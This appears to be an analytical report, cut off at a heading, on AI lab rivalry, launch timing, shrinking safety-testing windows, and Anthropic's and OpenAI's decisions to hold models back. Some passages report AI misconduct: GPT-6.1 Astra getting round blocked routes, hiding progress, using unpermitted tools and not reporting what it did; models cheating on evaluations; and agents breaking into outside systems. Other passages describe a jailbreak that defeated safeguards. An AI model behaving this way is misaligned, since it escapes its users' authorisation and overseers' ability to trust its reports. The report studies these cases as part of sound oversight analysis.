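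| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Time apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Minutes |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Hours |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 with Intelligent UI | Same day |

The February launches look most like a contest. Both models were for coding and other computer work, and *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its model only minutes after Anthropic. OpenAI could not have built a model in that time, so either it had the model ready and chose when to release it, or the timing was a coincidence.

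The September launches attracted attention because both companies had just called for slower progress. In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a plan to "pace the frontier", and Altman had supported it. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, took the timing as a sign of the labs' heated rivalry. But the plan was to slow the most advanced models, and the companies were launching cheaper versions of existing ones. OpenAI often follows a flagship model with cheaper versions, and it had released GPT-6 Astra less than three weeks earlier.

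The prices are better evidence of competition than the shared date. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than the two-month-old Opus 5. OpenAI set prices 50% below a promotional rate for its previous generation. An economist at the payments company Ramp told Nolan the two labs were in a price war. Both companies said they were passing on savings from more efficient models, so falling costs explain some of the cuts. A price war also isn't quite racing pressure, since a lab can compete on price without releasing anything early.

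The October products are very different. 吕 (2026), in *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that OpenAI added an interface that creates charts, forms and small tools for the user's task, while Anthropic released a small model for cheap, frequent use. Anthropic had said on 22 September that Haiku 5.5 would arrive in the coming weeks, so it was going to launch the model around then whatever OpenAI did.

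### How often would this happen by chance?

Two labs that ignore each other will still share some launch dates. If one lab launches on *a* days and the other on *b* days, out of *n* working days, then:

expected shared dates = *a* × *b* / *n*

If two labs each picked 20 launch dates at random from a year of 250 working days, they would share 1.6 dates on average. They would share three or more in about 22% of years.

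The number of launches varies widely depending on what counts as one. The newsletter article *OpenAI vs. Anthropic vs. Google* counts at least 75 product updates from OpenAI and 65 from Anthropic between July and December 2025, but only three main models from OpenAI and four from Anthropic. Between January and 7 October 2026, OpenAI launched models on at least seven days, from GPT-5.3 Codex to the new GPT-6 interface, and Anthropic on at least ten, from Opus 4.6 to Haiku 5.5. The table leaves out weekends and American public holidays.

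| What counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Working days | Expected shared dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 20 | 20 | 250 | 1.6 |
| All updates, July–December 2025 | 75 | 65 | 126 | 23 |
| Main models, July–December 2025 | 3 | 4 | 126 | 0.1 |
| Model launches, January–7 October 2026 | 7 | 10 | 193 | 0.4 |

(The 23 allows for several updates from one lab falling on the same day.)

If every update counts, the two labs would share a date almost every week, so same-day releases would not be evidence of competitive pressure. Three shared dates in 2026 are surprising if only model launches count, because with launches spread evenly over the year, the probability of three or more by chance would be below 1%.

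But launches are not spread evenly. Nearly all the 2026 launches with known dates were on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. If the labs launch only on those three days, the expected number of shared dates rises by two thirds. Both labs also launched far more often in September and early October than earlier in the year. Allowing for both patterns raises the expected number to roughly 0.9, and the chance of three or more shared dates to about 6%.

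The three dates are also a biased sample, since people noticed them because rival labs launched on the same day. OpenAI's October launch was a new interface for an existing model and might not be on a list of model launches if Anthropic had released nothing that day. Other shared dates get little attention, such as 16 April 2026, when OpenAI released a rebuilt Codex app and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7.

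Launches that nearly coincide are even weaker evidence of competitive pressure. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 came out one week after Anthropic's latest model. Given the number of launches in 2026, about four pairs would fall within five working days of each other by chance.

Chance could therefore explain the shared dates, though it probably isn't the only cause. The February launches are the hardest to attribute to chance. If each lab picked a random time in an eight-hour working day, launches on the same day would be within 15 minutes of each other only about 6% of the time, or more often if both labs prefer the same hour of the morning. Labs can also learn about a rival's plans. The Verge's article on GPT-5.2 says that OpenAI's dates often shift because of technical problems, server shortages, or rivals' announcements and leaks.

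Even a deliberate match in timing doesn't necessarily mean that either lab hurried. A lab may hold back a finished model for a week and release it on the same day as a rival's to draw attention away from the rival's launch.

### What would measure pressure better

The most useful measure would be how far a lab moves a release from its planned date after a rival's launch.

Planned dates slip for many reasons, so the measure needs a comparison with periods when no rival launched anything:

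days gained under pressure = usual slip − slip after a rival's launch

Suppose a lab's releases normally slip by 12 days in the last two months before launch. If a rival launches something comparable during those months and the lab then releases 5 days ahead of plan, the release is 17 days earlier than the usual slip would predict. Comparing the release date only with the plan would show a gain of 5 days and miss the other 12.

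Calculating this requires dated copies of a lab's release calendar, including the products it postponed or cancelled, and the reasons for each change. Labs presumably have such records but don't publish them. Press reports are a poor substitute, because journalists are more likely to hear about a rushed release than about a date that stayed the same. Even a few complete calendars would be more informative than a long list of lags.

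Records of how labs move people and computing power, including what they put aside and for how long, would also show how much each lab was willing to give up to catch a rival. OpenAI's code red, for example, was partly a decision about resources, and it delayed work on agents and advertising. Release dates alone wouldn't show whether a lab sped up one product by delaying others.

Measuring the value of being first requires customer data. A lab could compare its sign-ups, cancellations and revenue in the weeks before and after a rival's launch, and check whether the customers it lost came back once it shipped a comparable feature. If most of them return, a short lead has little lasting value and close races should be less intense.

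Using only public dates, outsiders can check whether a lab is more likely to release something in the two weeks after a rival's launch than in other weeks. This test needs a complete list of launches, compiled without considering which ones seem to match. It should also allow for things that affect all labs at once, such as new chips, holidays and conferences. A rise in releases after rivals' launches would suggest that labs respond to one another, but it wouldn't distinguish a lab that hurried its work from one that had a release ready and was waiting to announce it.

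## Do short lags cut the time for safety testing?

Safety testing is an obvious place to save time when a lab wants to launch earlier, because much of it happens when the model is nearly finished and the rest of the company is waiting. Critics of the labs argue that competition is shrinking the testing window, which is the time safety testers have with a model before its release.

### What testers can do in days and in weeks

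Before a release, OpenAI estimates the severe risks listed in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the model. It is still developing its approach to harmful manipulation. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company checks whether a model behaves as intended through fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, which are deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour.

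Outside groups, including the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also test some models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes AISI's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI has 95 hacking exercises at four levels of difficulty and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's researchers took only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a trick that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried.

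Tests like these can fit into a few days if the lab lets testers process enough tokens. AISI found that results kept improving as it let the models process more tokens, up to 100 million per attempt. Ten attempts of that size, a billion tokens in total, take about 17 hours if the lab allows a million tokens a minute and about a week if it allows 100,000. Outside testers often share one rate-limited connection to the model, according to Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so the number of days alone doesn't reliably show how much testing took place.

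With several weeks, testers can report a fault, wait for the repair and try to break the repaired version. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI found the jailbreak, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. Several weeks also give testers time for trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. In three days, testers can mostly run exercises prepared in advance.

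A day of testing may also reveal less than it used to. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Good new tests are expensive too. The testing company EquiStamp wanted to build a harder hacking test around unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. In METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

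### How long testers have had

Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. By SemiAnalysis's figures, GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, so testers had it for most of that time.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It said in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system, had access for several months. But the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had only nine days for their tests, because executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which began on 14 May. Both accounts could be true, because the red teamers used unfinished versions from various stages of training, while the staff had to assess something close to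 the final model.

According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. City AM's version adds that testers sometimes had less than a week. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If so, testers with only a few days would have missed them.

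OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework*, which commits the company to measuring dangerous capabilities during development as well as before release.

OpenAI released o3 five days after the Financial Times report. METR said it had access to an earlier version of o3 for three weeks before launch, and that more effort might have brought out higher performance. OpenAI had announced o3 in December and invited safety researchers to apply for early access then, so a long gap between announcement and release doesn't guarantee every tester a long time with the model.

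Complaints continued in July 2026, when some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article doesn't name the testers or the models, so it can't show how common this was.

The same month saw four new model launches between 8 and 16 July, by Artificial Analysis's count, which looks like the sort of race in which testing would suffer. A post on the blog codingwithroby lists five models from five labs in the sixteen days from 1 July, but it includes Claude Fable 5, which was returning after a 19-day government suspension.

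One of those four, GPT-5.6, went through an extra round of testing. OpenAI first offered it to a limited group in late June, at the Trump administration's request, while the government assessed its hacking abilities, as Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported. OpenAI released it publicly about two weeks later, on 9 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Without the review, OpenAI would presumably have launched in June, so the extra testing brought the four launch dates closer together.

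| Model | Release | Testers | Reported window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not specified | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Over 100 outside red teamers | Several months, with unfinished versions |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's safety staff | Nine days |
| OpenAI models | Early 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes under a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with an earlier version |
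| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | US government | About two weeks |
| Models not named | Mid-2026 | Some outside testers | Days in some cases |

Testing windows have probably become shorter since GPT-4, because testers made the same complaint to different reporters more than a year apart. How much shorter is much less certain, because the table's rows describe different testers doing different jobs. A drop from six months to one week would be a 96% cut, and a drop to METR's three weeks would be an 88% cut.

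Competition has reportedly cut evaluation time by 40 to 60%, a figure often credited to RAND, a research organisation. The figure isn't reliable without a primary source that shows whose time it covers and how the researchers separated competition from other causes.

### Safety documents published after launch

Labs usually report their test results in a system card or model card. These have sometimes come out well after the product:

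| Product | Release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

A lab that publishes its safety test report late may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up. But until the report appears, customers can't check the test results for the model they're using.

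By calling an early version experimental or limiting it to one group of customers, a lab can match a rival sooner and leave the documentation until later. Google explained the missing Gemini document by saying that the first version was experimental. OpenAI published its document on deep research the day Plus subscribers got the tool, three weeks after Pro subscribers did. OpenAI's lag behind Google on deep research was therefore 53 days to the first release and 76 days to the fully documented product.

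### How much of a lead does testing use up?

The cost of testing to a lab in a race depends on how long its lead is:

share of the lead used = testing window / release lag

A 21-day testing window uses 40% of a 53-day lag, the median for first followers. The table compares three windows with that lag and with the 98-day median for all the frontier labs that followed.

| Testing window | 53-day lag | 98-day lag |
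|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 13% | 7% |
| 21 days | 40% | 21% |
| 180 days | 340% | 184% |

A lab that could launch 53 days ahead of its rival would launch about four months behind if it first spent six months on testing. A week of testing would still leave it 46 days ahead.

The ratio is meant for a lab deciding whether to add tests to a product that is otherwise ready. It overstates how much lead a lab lost to tests it has already run, because the measured lag begins only after those tests end. A lab that tested for 21 days and then was alone on the market for 53 days would have had 74 days alone without the tests, so testing used up 28% of its possible lead. The lab loses less if testing overlaps with other preparations, and it loses nothing against a rival that only copies, because the rival's release is delayed too.

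OpenAI's testing time seems to have shrunk faster than its leads. GPT-4 had six months of testing, about half the 352 days for which it then led the ECI. METR had three weeks with o3, only 10% of the 216 days for which OpenAI held the top place from o3's release. At GPT-4's proportion, o3 would have had about 110 days of testing. But OpenAI couldn't know in advance how long either lead would last, and Google had taken the top place three weeks before o3 came out. Other testers may also have had longer access to o3 than METR did.

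Even if short lags and short testing windows tend to occur together, the lags may not be the cause, because a follower can shorten its lag by testing less. A follower that tests for one week instead of three launches two weeks earlier, which cuts its lag by two weeks. When a leader shortens its testing, it also launches earlier, but this lengthens the follower's lag.

The reported rush before Google's conference is more direct evidence because it links a safety test to a specific rival. But it concerns only one model, and people inside the company may have disagreed about how much testing time was enough.

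### What happens to quality when scientists race

Researchers have measured the effect of racing on quality much more carefully in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 newly solved structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of quality, such as how much fine detail the experiment captured.

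They first estimated how attractive each project had been before anyone solved it. They did this by predicting its citations from facts that scientists already knew, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Compared with projects at the 10th percentile of this measure, those at the 90th were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve a race, up from about 6%. Scientists finished them two and a half months sooner, and the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

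Hill and Stein checked whether attractive proteins are just harder to solve well by looking at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide variety of proteins. These teams publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to worry about coming second. The quality of their structures also fell on attractive projects, but by less, and these projects took them slightly longer. After subtracting this pattern, Hill and Stein estimated that competition shortened attractive projects by more than four months, or about 20%, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average structure down to about the 34th percentile.

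They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, who imagined having early results for a project. Some read that a rival was very unlikely, and others that a rival was very likely. Those expecting a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17, but their score for planned quality checks fell by only 3.4%. Replication and extra experiments fell by more, between 5 and 10%. At least in their survey answers, these scientists were much more willing to give up time than checks. In a larger version with 8,237 researchers, those in other fields also said they would work faster, and in most fields they said they would do fewer checks.

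Hill and Stein compared projects that turned out to have a close rival with those that didn't. The projects with a rival took about five months less, but quality was almost the same. They think this comparison hides most of the effect of competition, because scientists respond to rivals they fear and often don't know whether one exists. Release lags have the same weakness, because they measure how close the rival turned out to be, which may be very different from what the lab expected while it was testing.

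### What a study of AI labs would need

Hill and Stein needed comparable projects, a way to tell which ones were competing, a measure of how attractive each was in advance, and a measure of quality. For AI, matched features could roughly supply the first two. Labs' revenue forecasts from before the work began could measure how attractive each project was, if the labs shared them.

The quality of safety testing is the hardest thing to measure, because nothing in a safety test corresponds to the level of detail in a protein structure. Researchers could record what share of the planned tests finished before launch and whether the testers had the final version of the model. They could also count the serious faults found in the first three months after launch, adjusted for the number of users, since more users have more chances to find faults.

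The study would also need some releases that faced little competition, to serve as a comparison like the structural genomics groups. Models that a lab builds only for its own staff might work, although their risks are different.

Sample size would be a serious problem. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two equal groups, with the usual 80% chance of success, takes about 200 releases in total. Five labs that each released a major model every 50 days would need five and a half years to produce that many. Detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations would take only about 64 releases, or less than two years.

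A survey experiment would be much quicker. Researchers could describe the same imaginary model to testers at several labs, tell half of them that a rival will launch next week, and ask all of them which tests they would drop. As in the biologists' survey, people may not admit that they would cut corners.

Hill and Stein also set out conditions under which racing does harm in other fields, and AI may not meet them all. Coming second must be damaging, but Altman said Gemini 3 damaged OpenAI less than the company had feared. More time must also improve quality, but an extra week may not help outside testers much if they mainly lack computing power or access.

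### Other reasons for short windows

Labs now release models more often, so each one usually differs less from the last. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, 50 days of progress is about two points. When a model is only slightly better than the last, testers can reuse much of their previous work. A lab that releases a model every 50 days and tests each for three weeks does about 153 days of testing a year, not far below the six months for GPT-4. At one week per model, the total is only about 51 days. Smaller steps can therefore explain a fall in testing time per model from months to weeks more easily than a fall to days. Small steps can still add up to a dangerous ability that no single test was long enough to find.

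Automation is another partial explanation. A program can run thousands of test questions overnight, work that would once have taken a team weeks. Automation is less useful for finding unexpected behaviour, because someone has to notice the behaviour before anyone can write a test for it.

Chan thinks outside testers get short windows and limited access because they are in a weak position. Companies give them access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. If he is right, a lab with no close rival might still give outsiders only a few days.

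Labs are also moving some tests earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important time to test, because a capable model with bad goals could do harm during training or internal tests. A week before Axios published its article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still testing them.

OpenAI's rules changed in this direction during the autumn. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. For its Astra models, OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test before wider use by staff. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release, with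 separate safeguards for each stage. Under such rules, a model could spend two months in tests and then three days with outsiders before launch. Counting only those three days would make its testing look far more rushed than it was.

Rules like these need people to carry them out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

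Some cases also suggest that labs can test thoroughly under close competition. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 within hours of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026. Nolan reported Anthropic's statement that the model had been through its most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it. This is the company's own description, and it doesn't include how many days the testing took. Opus 5.5 was also a cheaper model at about the level of one Anthropic already sold, so it had fewer new abilities to test. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 during a code red, but said outside testers had used it for several weeks. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, despite strong competition.

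A pilot that OpenAI began in November 2026 may produce better records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a secure place to work inside the company, with rules for settling disputes and publishing results. If these groups publish the date they received each version of a model and the tests they had to leave out, outsiders could compare testing windows across releases without relying on anonymous complaints.

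## What happened when one lab held a model back?

Unilateral restraint means delaying or limiting a model without a promise from rivals to do the same. If rivals can match the model within weeks, a lab that holds back will probably lose its lead and do little to keep others from getting a dangerous ability. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a powerful model in 2026, which provides some evidence on both points.

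### Claude Mythos from February to June

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos, the first of a more capable class of model, in February 2026. A data leak revealed it to the public in March, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to defend software against attack.

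In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the model it was holding back could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such models to everyone. It gave early access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

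On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that, as far as the company knew, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Anthropic made a general release a week later.

Claude Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only the vetted partners received, but it has extra safeguards. When a customer's request touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that these safeguards also caught harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. Broad safeguards are easier to build than precise ones, which partly explains how the company could be ready a week after saying it wasn't.

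Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 then because it was more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, which gave it a commercial reason to have its best model on sale.

The public therefore got the model 105 days after Anthropic's staff and 63 days after the partners. Customers lost access within days. In mid-June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

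### Did OpenAI catch up in sixteen days?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and opened it to developers the next day (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). A week later, the UK's AISI published a comparison that seemed to show the two models performing equally well.

On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder. Mythos completed AISI's simulated network exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than GPT-5.5. Mythos's expert score was 73% in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, so its own results varied by more than the gap between the two models.

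Many people concluded that Anthropic's caution had achieved very little. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that anyone could use OpenAI's model. He also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more help from the user.

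AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the same network exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and a second exercise, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The article gives GPT-5.5's result on the first exercise as 3 of 10 instead of 2.

Ten attempts are too few for a firm conclusion. If the two models were equally good, chance would still produce a split of 6 to 3 or wider in Mythos's favour about 18% of the time, and a split of 3 to 0 about 11% of the time. But both results favour Mythos, and a larger collection of tests supports them.

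Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Allowing for the 16 days between them, GPT-5.5 was about three and a half months of progress behind Mythos. The intervals overlap, so the true gap could be much smaller.

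According to Epoch AI, the confusion arose partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger one. The 16-day match was therefore with a version the partners weren't using. Several tests were also too easy to separate the models, because both scored near the maximum.

### The Chinese followers

Z.ai, a Chinese lab also known as Zhipu, released the next challenger, GLM-5.2, on 13 June with downloadable weights. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that the model was roughly in the same range as Mythos on targeted bug-finding tasks. But AISI found that on its own narrow cyber tasks GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which would put it a full step behind Mythos.

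Both findings can be right, because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Epoch AI thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos's big advance was in exploiting them. A rival could therefore match Mythos at finding flaws fairly soon and still be well behind at exploiting them.

GLM-5.3, launched in August, came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws, higher than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploiting real flaws, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. The ExploitBench result is more informative because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have reached CyberGym's practical ceiling.

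In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). Companies don't usually exaggerate how good a rival's product is, but Anthropic favours export controls on China, and a strong Chinese model helps make the case for them.

| Claimed match with Mythos | Rival's release | Days after partner preview | Days after staff access |
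|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with the early version | 23 April | 16 | 58 |
| GLM-5.2, at finding bugs | 13 June | 67 | 109 |
| GLM-5.3, nearly, at exploits | Mid-August | About 130 | About 170 |

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. One Chinese lab nearly had one within two and a half months.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

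In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a post on X that Constantin quotes that by holding Mythos back the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A lead of several months fits Epoch AI's estimate for exploits. The lead in general capability was probably shorter, since GPT-5.5 Pro roughly matched Mythos on the ECI within two months of Anthropic's staff getting Mythos.

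The delay changed which lab released to the public first. If Anthropic had made its model generally available on 7 April, it would have been 16 days ahead of OpenAI instead of 47 days behind.

Anthropic may not have been able to serve everyone in April. The Decoder mentions critics who attributed the slow rollout to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's launch plans give them some support, since subscribers were to have Fable 5 at no extra cost for only two weeks and then pay for usage until capacity improved. Mythos Preview was priced at $25 per million input tokens, against $10 for Fable 5, so it was probably more expensive to run. If Anthropic was short of computing power in April, it sacrificed less of its lead by holding the model back than it says.

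There is little public evidence that Anthropic lost customers. Investors weren't deterred, since they valued the company at $965 billion in May, when its best model was still off the market. Bove wrote that once Fable 5 returned in July, the competitive position was the same as before the suspension. That suggests two weeks without its best model did Anthropic no lasting harm, although rivals had little time to take advantage.

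Anthropic's limits on what customers may do with its models seem to have done more visible commercial damage than its delay in releasing one. Its clearest lost customer was the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools for research and intelligence analysis, according to a BBC report cited in *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Amodei also said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

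The delay also applied only to sales, so Anthropic gave up much less than it would have by holding back research. Its engineers could use Mythos for their own work from February, and the company kept whatever help the model gave with building the next one. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

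### What defenders gained

By early June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Some of that rise came from the partners searching much harder than before, because they had up to $100 million of free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than previous tools.

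Even a short head start can be useful, however. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and one of the partners, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of its usual security testing in under three weeks. At anything like that speed, the 16 days before GPT-5.5 were enough for a partner to search its most important code but not to repair it. Anthropic said in June that partners were now held up by checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than by finding them.

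The 150 organisations that joined later, on 2 June, had a much shorter head start. They got Mythos only a week before Fable 5 went on general sale. They still had one advantage afterwards, because Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model and Mythos 5 doesn't. If the safeguards held, Anthropic's general release never gave attackers the full hacking ability. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no way around all of the safeguards in more than 1,000 hours, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

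Rival models, whose release Anthropic could not control, limited the defenders' head start. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, but AISI's researchers defeated them in six hours. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after launch, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's controls. The partners had a head start of between two weeks and four and a half months, depending on which rival counts as a real equal.

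The developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day it was announced (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). After AISI's first comparison, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. The later tests weaken that objection. GPT-5.5's release did no obvious harm, but the model was probably much less able to exploit flaws than the one Anthropic was withholding.

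### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put its new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, but shelved it on the eve of its developer conference on 29 September. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said Astra was much better at many complex reasoning tasks but fell short on two requirements. It did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it did not clearly report what it had done. 梁 writes that when testers blocked the usual way to do a task, Astra tended to get round the restriction, hide its progress or try tools it had no permission to use.

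OpenAI's reasons differed from Anthropic's. Mythos mainly endangered third parties whose software an attacker might break into, whereas an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work endangers the customer who pays for it. Investment bank analysts quoted by 梁 considered the delay commercially sensible, because a data leak or sabotage could have brought lawsuits and lost OpenAI its large clients. The company was also under scrutiny because Australia's prime minister had revealed days earlier that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. A company that sells to businesses has good reason not to ship a faulty product, so this kind of restraint needs less explaining.

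The delay left a much smaller gap in OpenAI's product range than the missing flagship suggests, and the company seems to have kept competing. It introduced Dots, an agent that keeps working in the cloud after the user goes offline, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a model it said was almost as good as Astra at coding and operating a computer, for a fifth of the price. The manager in charge of Codex then promised that on each of the next 28 days the company would either ship a clear improvement or reset users' usage limits.

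In the same weeks, Anthropic also offered Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it advertised as 30% faster and 30% cheaper, and on 7 October it released Claude Haiku 5.5. It widened security professionals' access to its strongest models too. The two new models competed mainly on price, and OpenAI already had Sol in that part of the market.

OpenAI released a later flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the wait for a new top model was between a few days and two months, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch.

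OpenAI continued to attract investment in the meantime. SoftBank invested a further $10 billion on 1 October, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The SoftBank payment was the third of its size, so it may have been agreed before anyone knew of the delay. As with Anthropic, there is no clear sign of lost customers, though there may have been few to lose because a close substitute was on sale within days.

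### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI also paused some development work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported at the time. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

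A pause in training is a more serious restraint than a late launch, because it delays later models too. But a pause may not show up in release dates. On 22 September, two days into the second pause, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of a new Claude model. Someone measuring only release lags would have concluded that OpenAI was racing at full speed, even though it had halted its most advanced training.

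Both pauses were short, about 25 days in total, and the second was a response to a specific failure. They show that a leading lab can stop for two weeks in a close race, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it would do so without an incident forcing the decision.

### Do rivals copy restraint?

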